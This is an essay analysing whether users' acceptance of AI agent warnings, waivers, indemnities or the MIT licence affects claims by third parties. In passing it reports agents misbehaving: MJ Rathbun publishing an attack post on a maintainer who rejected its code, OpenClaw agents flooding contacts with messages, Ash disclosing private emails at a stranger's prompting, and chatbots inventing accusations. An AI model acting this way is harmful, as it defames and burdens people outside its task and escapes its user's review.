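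The most famous case concerns the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island that threw its riders off their feet. James Murphy watched other people tumble before he got on, then fell and broke his kneecap. A jury found for him, but the Court of Appeals of New York reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial in *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929). Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a fall was "the very hazard that was invited and foreseen". Simons (2002), in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, calls Cardozo's description of the ride somewhat misleading because the belt was only sixteen inches wide, moved at almost seven miles an hour, and had its padded walls at least six feet away.

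Suppose the belt had thrown Murphy into a spectator and broken the spectator's arm. The park could have proved that Murphy knew about the falls and chose to ride, but that would not have been a defense against the spectator's claim, because the spectator had made no such choice.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow. In an example from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965), one person recklessly sets off fireworks in a public place. A second person comes to watch, knowing the danger, and a third comes without realising it, though he should have. A stray rocket injures them both. Only the third person can recover damages.

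Acceptance of a risk also applies only to a particular defendant. In another of the Restatement's examples, a passenger accepts a lift from a driver she knows is incompetent and is hurt when he collides with a second careless driver. Even if her acceptance completely bars a claim against the first driver, she can still sue the second.

Chris Boyd's agreement to OpenClaw's setup warning would be useful evidence of what he knew if he sued over his own wasted time. But if one of his contacts sued, the defendant would need evidence that she knew Boyd had given an agent access to his messages, understood that it might flood her phone, and freely chose to take that risk. Boyd's wife may have known about the experiment, but the "random contacts" probably didn't.

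### Waivers, taking part and shared fault

A person can accept a risk expressly, as a climber does by signing a gym's waiver. An enforceable waiver protects a defendant more than the traditional defence does. In Simons's example, a woman releases a health club from claims for negligence, and the release can bind her even if she didn't know about the specific hazard that later injures her. Stein counts at least forty-six states that allow waivers in some form, though courts are less willing to enforce them for essential services such as medical care, or for reckless conduct.

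A company's terms for a hosted agent might therefore defeat a user's claim over a failure the user never imagined. OpenClaw's warning contains no waiver of claims, so a defendant relying on it would need the traditional defence, which raises harder questions about what the user understood.

The American Law Institute's current rule on waivers is in section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000). Where contract law and the law governing the claim permit it, "a contract between the plaintiff and another person" that absolves that person of liability for future harm prevents the plaintiff from recovering from them. If a tenant's AI agent posts a false review of the landlord and the landlord sues OpenAI, the rule doesn't apply because OpenAI's contract is with the tenant rather than the plaintiff.

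People can also accept a risk by taking part in something. *Knight v. Jewett*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1992, arose from a casual game of touch football at a Super Bowl party. Michael Jewett knocked Kendra Knight over and stepped on her hand, one play after she had asked him to be less rough. Three operations failed, and she lost her little finger. The court ruled for Jewett. The lead opinion based the result on the limited duty that players in such a game owe each other, and rejected the theory that Knight had consented to his carelessness.

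*Knight* splits the old defence in two. Primary assumption of risk applies when the defendant had no duty to protect the plaintiff from the risk, because of the nature of the activity and each side's relationship to it. The claim fails completely. Secondary assumption of risk applies when the plaintiff knowingly faces a danger that the defendant's breach of duty created. The jury then divides the loss according to responsibility. For example, if a developer's carelessness costs a user $10,000, and the jury puts 40% of the responsibility on the user for switching off approvals despite knowing the danger, the user recovers $6,000.

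By Stein's count, forty-eight states still recognise assumption of risk as a defence in some form, while Massachusetts and Connecticut have abolished it by statute. Most of the states that have limited the defence have limited only secondary assumption of risk.

The user's acceptance of risk still doesn't count against an outsider. In *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012), a case about bumper cars, the Supreme Court of California described the no-duty rule as governing what an activity's participants and operators owe to "other participants". Boyd's contacts weren't participants in his experiment with OpenClaw. Shared fault reduces a plaintiff's damages because of the plaintiff's own conduct, and Boyd's contacts don't seem to have done anything wrong by receiving a text. A developer may sometimes pay less because the user was also careless, but that reduction divides liability between wrongdoers and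 doesn't depend on anyone's consent.

Simons thinks the traditional defence was much too broad and would keep it, if at all, for two kinds of plaintiff. One actually prefers the dangerous option, like a passenger who urges the driver to speed. The other insists on dealing with the defendant, like a stranded motorist who asks a drunk driver for a lift. Some users of agents fit the first description well. The person behind the agent MJ Rathbun had told it not to ask before replying, so that person would have a weak complaint about the lack of a confirmation step. Matplotlib's maintainers, however, had expressed the opposite preference in their rule on contributions.

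### Contracts and people outside them

Contract law also protects outsiders. Under the doctrine of privity of contract, two people can't sign away a third person's rights.

English law has relaxed the other part of the privity doctrine, which used to stop outsiders from enforcing a contract made for their benefit. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, they can now enforce a term that benefits them, including one that excludes their liability, if the contract identifies them by name or description and the parties didn't intend otherwise. A developer's terms could therefore protect a separate model provider against claims by the user. But the Act doesn't allow the developer and the user to impose the same exclusion on someone outside the contract, such as the user's landlord.

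Another English statute, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, restricts disclaimers even against people who have seen or accepted them. A business can't use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude liability for other losses from negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable. Under section 2(3), agreeing to such a term or knowing about it doesn't by itself show that a person voluntarily accepted the risk. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now applies similar rules to businesses' terms and notices for consumers, and product liability law has its own rule against disclaimers.

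The rules on notices matter because a company might try to disclaim liability to outsiders directly, for example by ending every email its agents send with "An AI agent wrote this message. Rely on it at your own risk." In England, reading that line wouldn't by itself amount to accepting the risk. But the 1977 Act mostly concerns business liability, so it wouldn't govern a footer that a private person added to personal messages.

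### Stein's account of the defence for AI

Stein is mainly concerned with people who choose to use AI. Early adopters are eager volunteers, but they seldom understand the technology, and even its makers may not know all its risks. The assumption of risk defence will fail in nearly every AI case if courts require users to have known the risks in detail, but most injured users will recover nothing if courts treat enthusiasm for a new product as acceptance of whatever it does.

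Stein considers five groups: private users, guests in a home, customers in a shop, employees, and bystanders in public places. Voluntary acceptance is easiest to prove against private users and hardest to prove against bystanders. Her main example of a bystander is the pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona. Uber settled, and Stein explains that it couldn't have relied on the assumption of risk defence because the pedestrian had neither known nor accepted the technology's risks. In an earlier case about a road-building machine, an Illinois court found it "difficult to visualize" any facts that would make the defence work against a bystander.

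In one of the rare exceptions, a court allowed an assumption of risk defence against a woman after a co-worker backed a forklift into her. It noted that the forklift's mirrors, flashing light and beeper were there to warn bystanders, not the driver. Those warnings were directed at the person who got hurt, whereas OpenClaw's warning never reaches the user's contacts.

For personal agents, Stein's account works best for users and some of their friends. She compares guests around AI devices to passengers in early cars. Wisconsin courts once held that passengers assumed the risk of bad driving if it had gone on long enough for them to notice and they hadn't protested. Suppose a friend of Kyle Wild knows that his agent writes his texts, has seen it get dates wrong, and still makes dinner plans through it. If she turned up on the wrong night, the friend would be in a similar position, because her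 own experience of the agent would count against her, whatever terms Wild had accepted. Wisconsin eventually dropped the rule for car passengers, largely because drivers had come to carry insurance.

Stein's account is harder to apply to strangers. A shopper can usually see the robot in the aisle and walk around it, but Scott Shambaugh couldn't see what MJ Rathbun was writing about him until it appeared online. She also concentrates on robots and vehicles, because she expects physical machines to cause most of the injuries that tort law remedies. Personal agents can damage a reputation or lose somebody's money without causing physical harm, and claims for those losses face additional obstacles, especially when the loss is purely financial.

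Stein proposes that courts expect fuller disclosure from companies that want to use the defence. She also proposes that courts hold people without specialist experience to an objective standard, by asking whether a reasonable person would have known and appreciated the risk. She intends this standard to stop users from benefiting from a new technology while remaining ignorant of dangers that other people understand.

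As agents become common, a reasonable person with an inbox will know that some messages come from software and that software makes mistakes. If an objective standard applied to outsiders, a defendant could therefore establish knowledge of the risk without investigating the particular recipient. The outcome would then depend much more on whether the recipient had accepted the risk voluntarily.

### Do people who use email accept some automated nuisance?

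The best argument for extending the defence relies on the outsiders' behaviour, not on the user's acceptance. Anyone with an email address knows it will receive automated junk, and a software project that takes pull requests from strangers will get some bad ones. Matplotlib's maintainers knew this when MJ Rathbun arrived, and they kept the project open to outside contributions anyway. Under the reasoning in *Knight*, a ski resort has no duty to flatten its moguls because they are an inherent part of the slope. A defendant could argue that some automated nuisance is likewise an inherent part of an open channel.

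This argument is persuasive for ordinary spam. Recipients know about spam, have filters, and can delete what gets through in seconds. A single clumsy pull request is probably similar, since the maintainer can close it with a click. A legal duty never to send one would discourage human beginners as well as agents.

But people don't excuse carelessness just by knowing that it may happen. The Supreme Court of California gave the example of driving in *Knight*. Drivers know that others may drive badly, yet they don't consent to being hit and can expect compensation if they are. Skiers accept the risk of moguls but not of a neglected towrope, even at a resort that they know has neglected its towropes before. Similarly, a person can know that agents malfunction and still be entitled to reasonable care from whoever runs one.

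The argument's reach depends on which risks the outsider knew about and which they could reasonably have avoided. Boyd's contacts knew about spam, but messages from a friend's account get past both the filters and the caution that people use against strangers. They could have blocked him, but then they would have lost touch with him. Matplotlib's maintainers had published a rule to keep automated submissions out, so it would be odd to treat them as having accepted violations of it.

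Private emails are a closer case. Stein discusses criminal cases in which American courts held that a person who confides in someone assumes the risk that the listener will repeat or record it. A defendant could make the same argument about the people whose messages the agent Ash disclosed, because anyone who sends an email knows that the recipient might forward it. This argument has some force when the recipient chooses to forward the email, but less when a stranger prompts the recipient's software to disclose it, since the sender trusted a person's discretion and may not have known that the software had access. The criminal cases also concern what evidence the police may obtain, and Stein leaves open whether their idea of consent should apply in tort law.

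A fabricated accusation is at the other extreme. Suppose an agent publishes an invented story that names a maintainer and says he takes bribes to approve code. Running an open project exposes him to bad code and rude comments, but being falsely accused of a crime isn't an inherent risk of reviewing code, just as a broken towrope isn't an inherent risk of skiing. He could have avoided the accusation only by approving whatever agents submitted or by giving up the work. Consent to a publication can defeat a defamation claim, but only if the person defamed gave it.

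The argument that a third party harmed by an AI agent could have stayed offline resembles one that courts once accepted from employers. Simons describes a Massachusetts worker who complained that hatchets might fall from a rack above him. His employer answered that "he would have to use the racks or leave". He stayed, a hatchet fell on him, and in 1900 the court held that he had voluntarily assumed the risk. Later courts took the requirement of free choice more seriously. In *Nalwa*, which Stein quotes, the Supreme Court of California described recreation as "voluntary in a manner employment and daily transportation are not". For most adults, email is now much closer to daily transportation than to recreation.

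### Accepting a risk and imposing one

A moral argument supports the same distinction. Someone who rides the Flopper weighs their own enjoyment against the risk of their own injury. A user who lets an agent send messages gets the convenience and can switch the agent off, while the user's contacts bear part of the risk and have no control over the agent. The user can choose to tolerate the agent's mistakes but has no authority to make that choice for anyone else.

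Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a presumption that everyone has a moral right not to be put at risk by others, for example in their health or property. An obvious objection is that letting each person veto such risks would rule out most ordinary activities. Driving through a town endangers pedestrians, and anyone who cooks for guests might poison them.

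Hansson accepts the objection, so he allows exceptions to the right. He thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian puts up with cars because she also rides in them and gets deliveries from them, and because drivers have to follow rules made partly for her safety. The American legal scholar George Fletcher made a related argument in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He argued that people who impose roughly equal risks on each other don't owe compensation merely for doing so, but that someone who imposes a much greater risk than he receives should pay for the harm it causes.

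Personal agents might eventually pass these tests. If most people had one, and the agents made it easier to book a plumber or find a time to meet, everyone would put up with a few muddled messages in return for something they also used. Wild's comparison of his agent to a human employee supports this, because assistants have always made mistakes that affect their boss's contacts, and nobody asks the contacts for permission before hiring one. But the comparison is also awkward for users, because employers generally have to pay for the wrongs that employees commit at work.

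This defence of agents is hard to extend to Shambaugh's case. He got nothing from MJ Rathbun in return for the risk, imposed no similar risk on its user, and didn't know who the user was. Volunteer maintainers are in much the same position when they reject code from agents that other people run for their own purposes.

Hansson's test leaves open questions such as who judges whether a system is fair and how much advantage is enough. A utilitarian would avoid these questions by asking whether personal agents do more good than harm overall, and might approve of them even if some strangers lost out. But they would still count a stranger's loss in full, whether or not the user had clicked "yes" during setup.

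## When a warning to the user does affect another person's claim

A user can't consent for a stranger, but a warning to the user can still affect the stranger's lawsuit for other reasons. In May 2025 an American radio host lost a defamation case against OpenAI, partly because of warnings the company had shown to someone else.

### Defamation and what the reader understood

Defamation is the tort of communicating a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The person described does not need to have seen the statement, but someone else must have. The claim also depends on how a reasonable reader would have understood the statement, so a warning that changes that understanding can weaken the claim even if the person described never saw the warning.

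In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the reader was Frederick Riehl, a journalist researching a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually invented an account in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, the radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl already had a copy of the complaint, and within an hour and a half he knew the accusation was false.

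Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and the court ruled for the company without a trial on three separate grounds. First, the court held that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have taken the output as stating actual facts. OpenAI had repeatedly warned Riehl about errors, ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't read the document, and he knew from experience that it made things up. Second, the court found no evidence of negligence and counted OpenAI's warnings as a sign that the company had taken care. Third, Walters had admitted that the output did him no harm.

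The warnings to Riehl therefore hurt Walters's case in two ways. It's hard to tell whether they would have defeated it without its other weaknesses. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman (2025) considers the suit so weak that it offers only limited lessons, though he notes that lawsuits of this kind have no future if disclaimers alone can defeat them. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) stresses that the only known reader knew ChatGPT's limits and concluded that the output was false before acting on it.

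Google has since tried to use the decision against Robby Starbuck, an American activist who alleges that its AI products generated false reports of sexual assault accusations and criminal convictions against him. Google argued that its accuracy warnings prevented any reasonable person from relying on the outputs. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Without evidence, the judge could not determine "what disclaimer was presented to whom". Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

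This ruling lets Starbuck's case go ahead without deciding whether his allegations are true. His figure of 2.8 million recipients came from Google's AI, and the judge accepted it for now because an allegation need only be possible at this stage. But the ruling identifies a practical limit on *Walters*. A company that relies on a warning to change what readers understood will have to show that those readers received it.

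### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

A German court gave much less weight to what users supposedly know about AI. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted an interim injunction against Google to the publishing house behind the online shop Verlagshaus24 and to one of its subsidiaries. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam". People who ran that search saw an AI-generated overview above the ordinary results, which began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. The overview cited a law firm's article that was about a different company and didn't mention the publishers.

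Google argued that the links showed users that the information came from other websites. At the hearing, it added that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI-generated information and need to check it. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that whoever makes a statement is generally still liable for it even if users could disprove it through further research.

The court compared users of the overview to people who read only the front page of a magazine. German courts judge a headline by itself if it makes sense without the article inside. The overview was likewise a complete answer, and nothing in it indicated that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check. The court also observed that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

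The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Riehl had received repeated warnings, whereas the Munich court found none in the overview. Walters was also claiming damages and had to prove fault, while the publishers wanted an order to stop Google repeating the statements. Such an order doesn't depend on fault, according to the judgment's German text (LG München I, 2026). A prominent warning at the top of the overview might have changed the result, though the court's point about usefulness would still have counted against Google. A company that offers a feature as a substitute for reading the sources can't easily argue that no sensible person would believe it without reading them.

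The ruling may not last, since Google was set to appeal as of June 2026 (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). But other German courts have moved in a similar direction. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno) lists a Hamburg decision about a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm decision, based on unfair-competition law, that could go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

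### Readers who saw no warning

All these cases involve people who used an AI product and read its answer. Personal agents also write to people who have never used the product. Suppose a user asks her agent to tell her clients that her bookkeeper has left, and the agent emails 200 of them, falsely saying that she sacked him for theft. The message comes from her usual address. The clients have seen no disclaimer and have no reason to suspect that software wrote it.

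A reasonable reader in the clients' position would take the email as a statement of fact. The test that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would therefore help the bookkeeper, regardless of any warning the user had accepted. The number of readers would help him too. In England, as Tedone explains, a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult when the only reader didn't believe the statement but much easier when 200 clients did.

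The same is true of the agent MJ Rathbun's post about Scott Shambaugh, which appeared on a public blog without OpenClaw's setup warning. Many readers knew that an AI agent had written the post and may have discounted it, but some commenters still took the agent's side. A label on the post could have affected more readers. But they still wouldn't have known from "written by an AI agent" that a particular accusation was invented, and they might reasonably have assumed that the agent had checked it.

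A warning to the user can still be relevant to fault. It may help the developer, who can cite it as evidence of care, as OpenAI did. It may also hurt the user, because someone who accepted the warning can hardly claim to be surprised that the agent made something up.

General knowledge of that kind probably isn't enough to make the user liable. In *Walters*, the court refused to find OpenAI negligent merely because it knew ChatGPT could make mistakes. A user who had caught an agent inventing accusations and still let it publish posts without reading them would be in a much weaker position. Specific knowledge can also undermine a company's defence. Starbuck alleges he had notified Google's legal department before the statements he is suing over, and Adams treated those notices as possible evidence that Google knew about the problem and let it continue.

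### Warning the person who controls the danger

Outside defamation, a warning to one person can defeat another person's claim when that claim is based on a failure to warn. Manufacturers must give reasonable warnings about dangers that aren't obvious, but they often can't reach everyone at risk. A chainsaw maker, for example, doesn't know who will be walking through the woods, so it tells the operator to keep other people at a distance. If the operator ignores a clear instruction and injures a walker, the walker will struggle to show that the warning was inadequate, even though she never read the manual.

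The best-known example is the learned-intermediary rule for prescription drugs. A manufacturer that adequately informs the prescribing doctor has generally met its duty to warn, so a patient can't sue it for failing to warn them directly. An American appeals court introduced the phrase "learned intermediary" in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), about a drug that damaged a patient's eyesight. The company lost because it hadn't properly warned the doctors.

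The rule relies on doctors being trained to understand the information, applying it to each patient, and owing the patient their own duty of care. Courts have made exceptions where nobody does this. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man contracted polio after receiving a vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic. No doctor had weighed the risk for him individually, and the court held that the manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached the people taking the vaccine.

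A developer might argue, partly correctly, that the user of a personal agent is a similar intermediary. The user knows who the contacts are and decides which accounts the agent can reach, and the developer usually knows neither. But users are closer to the mass clinic than to the family doctor in that most have no training in the risks of agents, and they often use an agent so that they don't have to assess each message.

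American law also has a more general rule for ordinary products. A supplier may rely on someone else to protect the people at risk if that is reasonable, given how serious the danger is, how reliable the intermediary is, and how hard it would be to warn people directly. With AI agents, a direct warning is sometimes easy. An agent that writes an email can add a line identifying itself as the sender. That wouldn't mean recipients had accepted the risk, but it would give them a reason to check a strange payment request before acting on it.

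The warning must also cover the danger that caused the harm. OpenClaw's warning mostly concerns the user's own files and secrets, so it would be a weak answer to a claim by someone like Shambaugh. A more useful warning would tell the user that the agent can message anyone in their address book without showing them the message first, and would explain how to make the agent ask for approval. If a developer gave this warning clearly, it would have a good answer to a contact's claim of failure to warn.

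### When the user ignores the warning

A developer may go further and argue that the user's conduct was a superseding cause of the harm. This is a later act, usually by someone else, that a court considers important enough to end an earlier wrongdoer's liability. Courts ask, among other things, whether the earlier wrongdoer should have expected the later act.

Two American cases about cars show the difference. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Wagoner* (1946), Ford had discovered a fault in a hood catch and offered owners an extra catch for free. One owner refused it and later sold the car. The hood then flew up and caused an injury, and the Supreme Court of Tennessee held that the owner's refusal relieved Ford of liability. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), an owner took his Buick to a dealer and warned that it had no brakes. A mechanic who knew about the brakes forgot and drove the car into a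 colleague, who lost a leg. The Supreme Court of Michigan held General Motors liable for the defective brakes because it was foreseeable that somebody would be careless with such a car.

A user who switches off a working confirmation step after learning exactly what it prevents resembles the owner who refused Ford's catch. Someone who clicked "yes" months ago to a statement that agents are "inherently risky" is more like the forgetful mechanic. A developer who had complained that users don't read its guidelines, as Peter Steinberger did about OpenClaw, would have a harder time arguing in court that nobody could have expected users to ignore a warning.

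Courts also have less need for superseding cause than they once did. When judges had to place the whole loss on one defendant, the doctrine spared a company that played only a minor part in the accident. Most American states now let a jury divide responsibility by percentage, so a user's carelessness is more likely to reduce the developer's share than to eliminate it.

Even a perfect warning can defeat only the claim that the developer failed to warn, and an injured person can also claim that the design was unsafe. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) takes the position that a manufacturer can't substitute a warning for a reasonably safe design. In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), a refuse collector lost his foot to the compacting blade of a garbage truck. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a designer can't escape liability merely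 by warning of a serious injury that a slight change in design would prevent.

This limit is especially important to third parties because they can't follow a warning they never receive. For instance, an agent could pause after sending its twentieth message in an hour and wait for the user to confirm. That pause would have helped Chris Boyd's wife and contacts more than any warning on his setup screen. A developer could reasonably object that requiring approval for every message would ruin the product with constant interruptions, but ordinary users would seldom reach a limit like this one.

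### Relatives of the person who accepted the risk

Some people sue over an injury to someone else. After a death, relatives may claim for the income and support they have lost. A husband or wife may claim for loss of consortium, meaning the companionship and help lost because of their spouse's injury. Such claims are derivative to the extent that they depend on the injured person's own right to sue, and a waiver that person signed can then bind relatives who never signed it.

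American courts disagree about whether a release signed by one person bars claims by their family, even on very similar facts. In *Doherty v. Diving Unlimited International* (2020), a scuba diver drowned after signing a release for a promotional dive. The highest court in Massachusetts held that his family's wrongful-death claim derived from his own, so his release barred it. In *Gershon v. Regency Diving Center* (2004), a New Jersey appeals court held that another diver's release did not bar his family's claim, because he could give up his own claim but not one the legislature had created for his heirs. Ohio's Supreme Court similarly allowed an injured racing driver's wife to claim for loss of consortium in *Bowen v. Kil-Kare* (1992), despite the release he had signed.

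Each side has a reasonable argument. If relatives can sue despite a waiver, a diving school still faces the largest claims and may stop offering dives. But the relatives didn't choose the dive, and they need the money after a death.

This applies to few cases involving personal agents, because it requires a waiver and usually a physical injury. OpenClaw's setup warning doesn't contain a waiver. For example, an agent might reorder a user's heart medicine at the wrong strength, and the user might die. If he had validly released the agent's provider from liability, his family's claim could depend on whether Massachusetts or New Jersey law applied. In England, relatives can sue only if the dead person could have sued, but a business can't exclude liability for a death caused by its negligence.

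A person's claim isn't derivative just because they are related to the user. Boyd's wife received unwanted messages on her own phone. Any claim she had over them would be her own, and a waiver her husband signed wouldn't affect it.

### Who pays under an indemnity

An indemnity leaves the third party's claim intact but changes who ultimately pays. Suppose an agent's faulty design costs a supplier $40,000, and the supplier sues the developer and wins. The developer's terms require the user to reimburse the developer for claims arising from the agent's acts. If the user has only $5,000, the developer can recover at most that amount and must bear the remaining $35,000.

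The developer owes the supplier $40,000, and its contract with the user doesn't reduce that amount. It pays, then demands $40,000 from the user. It can collect at most $5,000, and possibly less, since the law usually protects some of a debtor's property. The developer therefore loses at least $35,000, which it may never recover.

The table compares this with three other situations. It leaves out legal costs and assumes that, without the indemnity, the developer has no claim against the user.

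| Situation | Supplier receives | Developer's final loss | User's final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer liable, no indemnity | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Developer liable, indemnity, user has $5,000 | $40,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 |
| Developer liable, indemnity, user can pay in full | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Only the user is liable and has $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

The supplier gets the same amount in the first three rows, so the developer's liability matters to it but the developer's indemnity does not. If only the user is liable, the supplier loses $35,000 because the user can't pay it.

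The developer's own finances matter too. If the developer had only $10,000 and no other debts, the supplier would get that $10,000 and still be owed $30,000. The developer could collect the user's $5,000 under the indemnity, which would bring the supplier's total to $15,000. An indemnity can thus slightly help an outsider when the company has little money.

It can also discourage an outsider from suing. One of Boyd's friends might be willing to sue a large company but hesitate on learning that the company would make Boyd cover the claim. The friend's legal rights would be unchanged, but the developer would benefit from the friend's reluctance to make Boyd pay.

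Users have some protection against such bills. Many American courts will make one party pay for another's negligence only if the indemnity clearly covers it, so a vague promise to repay "any claims" may not cover losses caused by the developer's own carelessness. In the United Kingdom, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. A private user would have an obvious reason to challenge a clause that made them pay $40,000 for a company's design mistake. If the challenge succeeded, the developer would bear the whole $40,000, but the supplier would keep its money either way.

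## Open-source licences and people who never accepted one

OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, which contains no indemnity, so if an outsider sues the developers, users haven't promised to repay them. The developers' written protection is the licence's two-sentence final paragraph. OpenClaw's code repository carries the notice "MIT © OpenClaw Foundation", and OpenClaw's *Credits* page names the same licence. The foundation, an American non-profit that now looks after the software, has made keeping OpenClaw under that licence part of its job.

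### The clause phrase by phrase

The standard text, the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*, offers the software "as is" and "without warranty of any kind, express or implied". A warranty is a promise about the quality of what someone supplies. Mitchell (2016) explains in *The MIT License, Line by Line* that nearly every American state has a commercial code that adds such promises to a sale unless the parties opt out. One, the warranty of merchantability, is that the goods are of at least average quality and fit for their ordinary purposes. Another applies when the seller knows that the buyer is relying on the seller to supply something for a particular purpose. The licence cancels both, along with any promise that the code doesn't infringe someone else's rights.

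Warranties are promises to buyers, so disclaiming them mostly affects buyers. But in the United States, section 2-318 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets some outsiders claim on a buyer's warranty, which could matter for paid software. States have enacted different versions of the section. The narrowest covers only physical injuries to members of the buyer's household and guests, while the broadest covers anyone the seller should have expected the goods to affect. If the seller validly sold the goods "as is", these outsiders have no warranty to claim on and must sue in tort.

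The second sentence protects "the authors or copyright holders". This is a large group on a project like OpenClaw because, as Mitchell points out, contributors generally keep the copyright in the code they write. A company that hosts the agent for customers is in the group only if it also wrote some of the code. The sentence excludes "any claim, damages or other liability", whereas commercial licences often cap liability at a multiple of the fees the customer paid.

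According to Mitchell, the words "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise" stop users from getting around the exclusion by changing the label on their claim. A user whose agent deletes her photographs might sue for both breach of contract and negligence, and courts sometimes read a general exclusion as covering only the contract claim. Mentioning tort widens the range of claims that users give up, but it doesn't extend the exclusion to strangers, even though they would normally sue in tort. Mitchell describes the clause as protection "against lawsuits by licensees", meaning those who receive the software under the licence.

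The last phrase, "arising from, out of or in connection with the Software", is as broad as the drafters could make it. Courts often read such broad clauses narrowly because they are wary of anyone who tries to escape all liability.

A more explicit clause wouldn't change the position of someone who never accepted the licence. The Blue Oak Model License provides that no contributor will be "liable to anyone", but only "as far as the law allows", and the law doesn't generally allow two people to cancel a third person's claim.

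The clause can protect developers against claims by users. Suppose an agent repeats the same mistake all night and uses up $300 of paid access to a model, and its user asks OpenClaw's developers for a refund. They charged her nothing, so they have nothing to refund, and they can cite the licence against a claim for the $300. She might try the model provider, which did charge her, but its own terms would apply. If the agent had also sent her landlord a false threat, the developers could not rely on the licence against the landlord, who never accepted it.

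### Licence or contract

Lawyers disagree about whether an open-source licence is a contract or a bare permission. If it is a contract, the user gives up claims in exchange for the code. A bare permission is like a farmer's sign allowing walkers to cross a field. The walkers haven't promised the farmer anything, but they can only use the field on the farmer's conditions.

Eben Moglen and the Free Software Foundation long argued for the second view, that a licence is not a contract. Mitchell's *The War on License Notices* (2020) finds this increasingly hard to defend, because copyright owners now sue for breach of contract as well as copyright infringement, even under the licences Moglen had in mind.

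The leading American case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), was about software for model railways. Robert Jacobsen accused Matthew Katzer, who sold competing software, of copying files from Jacobsen's open-source project without the credits that the licence required. According to the law firm Proskauer (2008), the central issue was whether such requirements limit the permission to use the files or are merely promises. The appeals court treated them as conditions of that permission, so a person who ignores them may be infringing copyright. Azzi (2010), in *CPR*, reads the decision as making open-source licences enforceable under both contract and copyright law.

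The dispute matters to users because a contract needs some form of agreement. Mitchell thinks disclaimers "probably shouldn't work on people who've never seen them". In his example, Dana publishes software for electric vehicles under a licence with a disclaimer. Sam reposts it on a hobbyists' forum without the licence, and Harry installs it in his golf cart, which drives into a wall and breaks his leg. Mitchell can imagine a court excusing Dana because she tried to make sure users would see the disclaimer. He can also imagine a court making Dana pay Harry and letting her recover the money from Sam, or holding Sam liable as the distributor.

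Harry chose to install the software. If the cart had hit his neighbour instead, her claim wouldn't depend on the dispute over whether the licence is a contract or a permission with conditions. She wasn't a party to any contract, and she didn't need permission, because walking past a golf cart doesn't infringe anyone's copyright. The same is true of someone who receives an agent's email.

A lawsuit over televisions might seem to complicate this. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, bought a Vizio television containing software under the GPL, a licence that requires distributors to share their source code. The Conservancy is suing as a consumer, not as an author of the code, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In December 2023, a California court let its contract claim proceed (DLA Piper, *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue*, 2024).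 One question was whether a buyer, as a third-party beneficiary (an outsider whom a contract was meant to benefit), can enforce a licence between the software's authors and Vizio. That question was still open in January 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026).

A win for the Conservancy would let more outsiders claim the benefits of open-source licences, but it wouldn't impose the burdens on people who don't seek those benefits. Someone who sues to enforce a licence may have to accept its limits too, whereas a person suing over a defamatory post isn't relying on the MIT licence.

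### The case for protecting volunteers

Even if the licence doesn't bind strangers, the law may have good reasons to protect people who give software away. Mitchell sees "something fundamental and fair about exempting developers who give their work away". A company can add the expected cost of accidents to its price and buy insurance with the money, but a free project has no price to raise. In early 2026, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was losing between $10,000 and $20,000 a month on the project.

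Developers also have little control over what happens to their code after release. Under the MIT licence, anyone can change it without asking. MJ Rathbun's user had told the agent not to check before replying. Someone who had once improved OpenClaw's calendar feature could hardly have prevented the agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, yet would be one of the software's "authors".

Another argument treats code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. American courts are also reluctant to make publishers pay when readers act on bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a reference book to pick and eat wild mushrooms. The court refused to treat the book's contents as a defective product, but it suggested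 that software that fails to do its job might be one, which limits how much the case helps people who publish agents. The speech argument also applies less well when an agent runs the code and emails a landlord, because the agent is then doing something rather than explaining how to do it.

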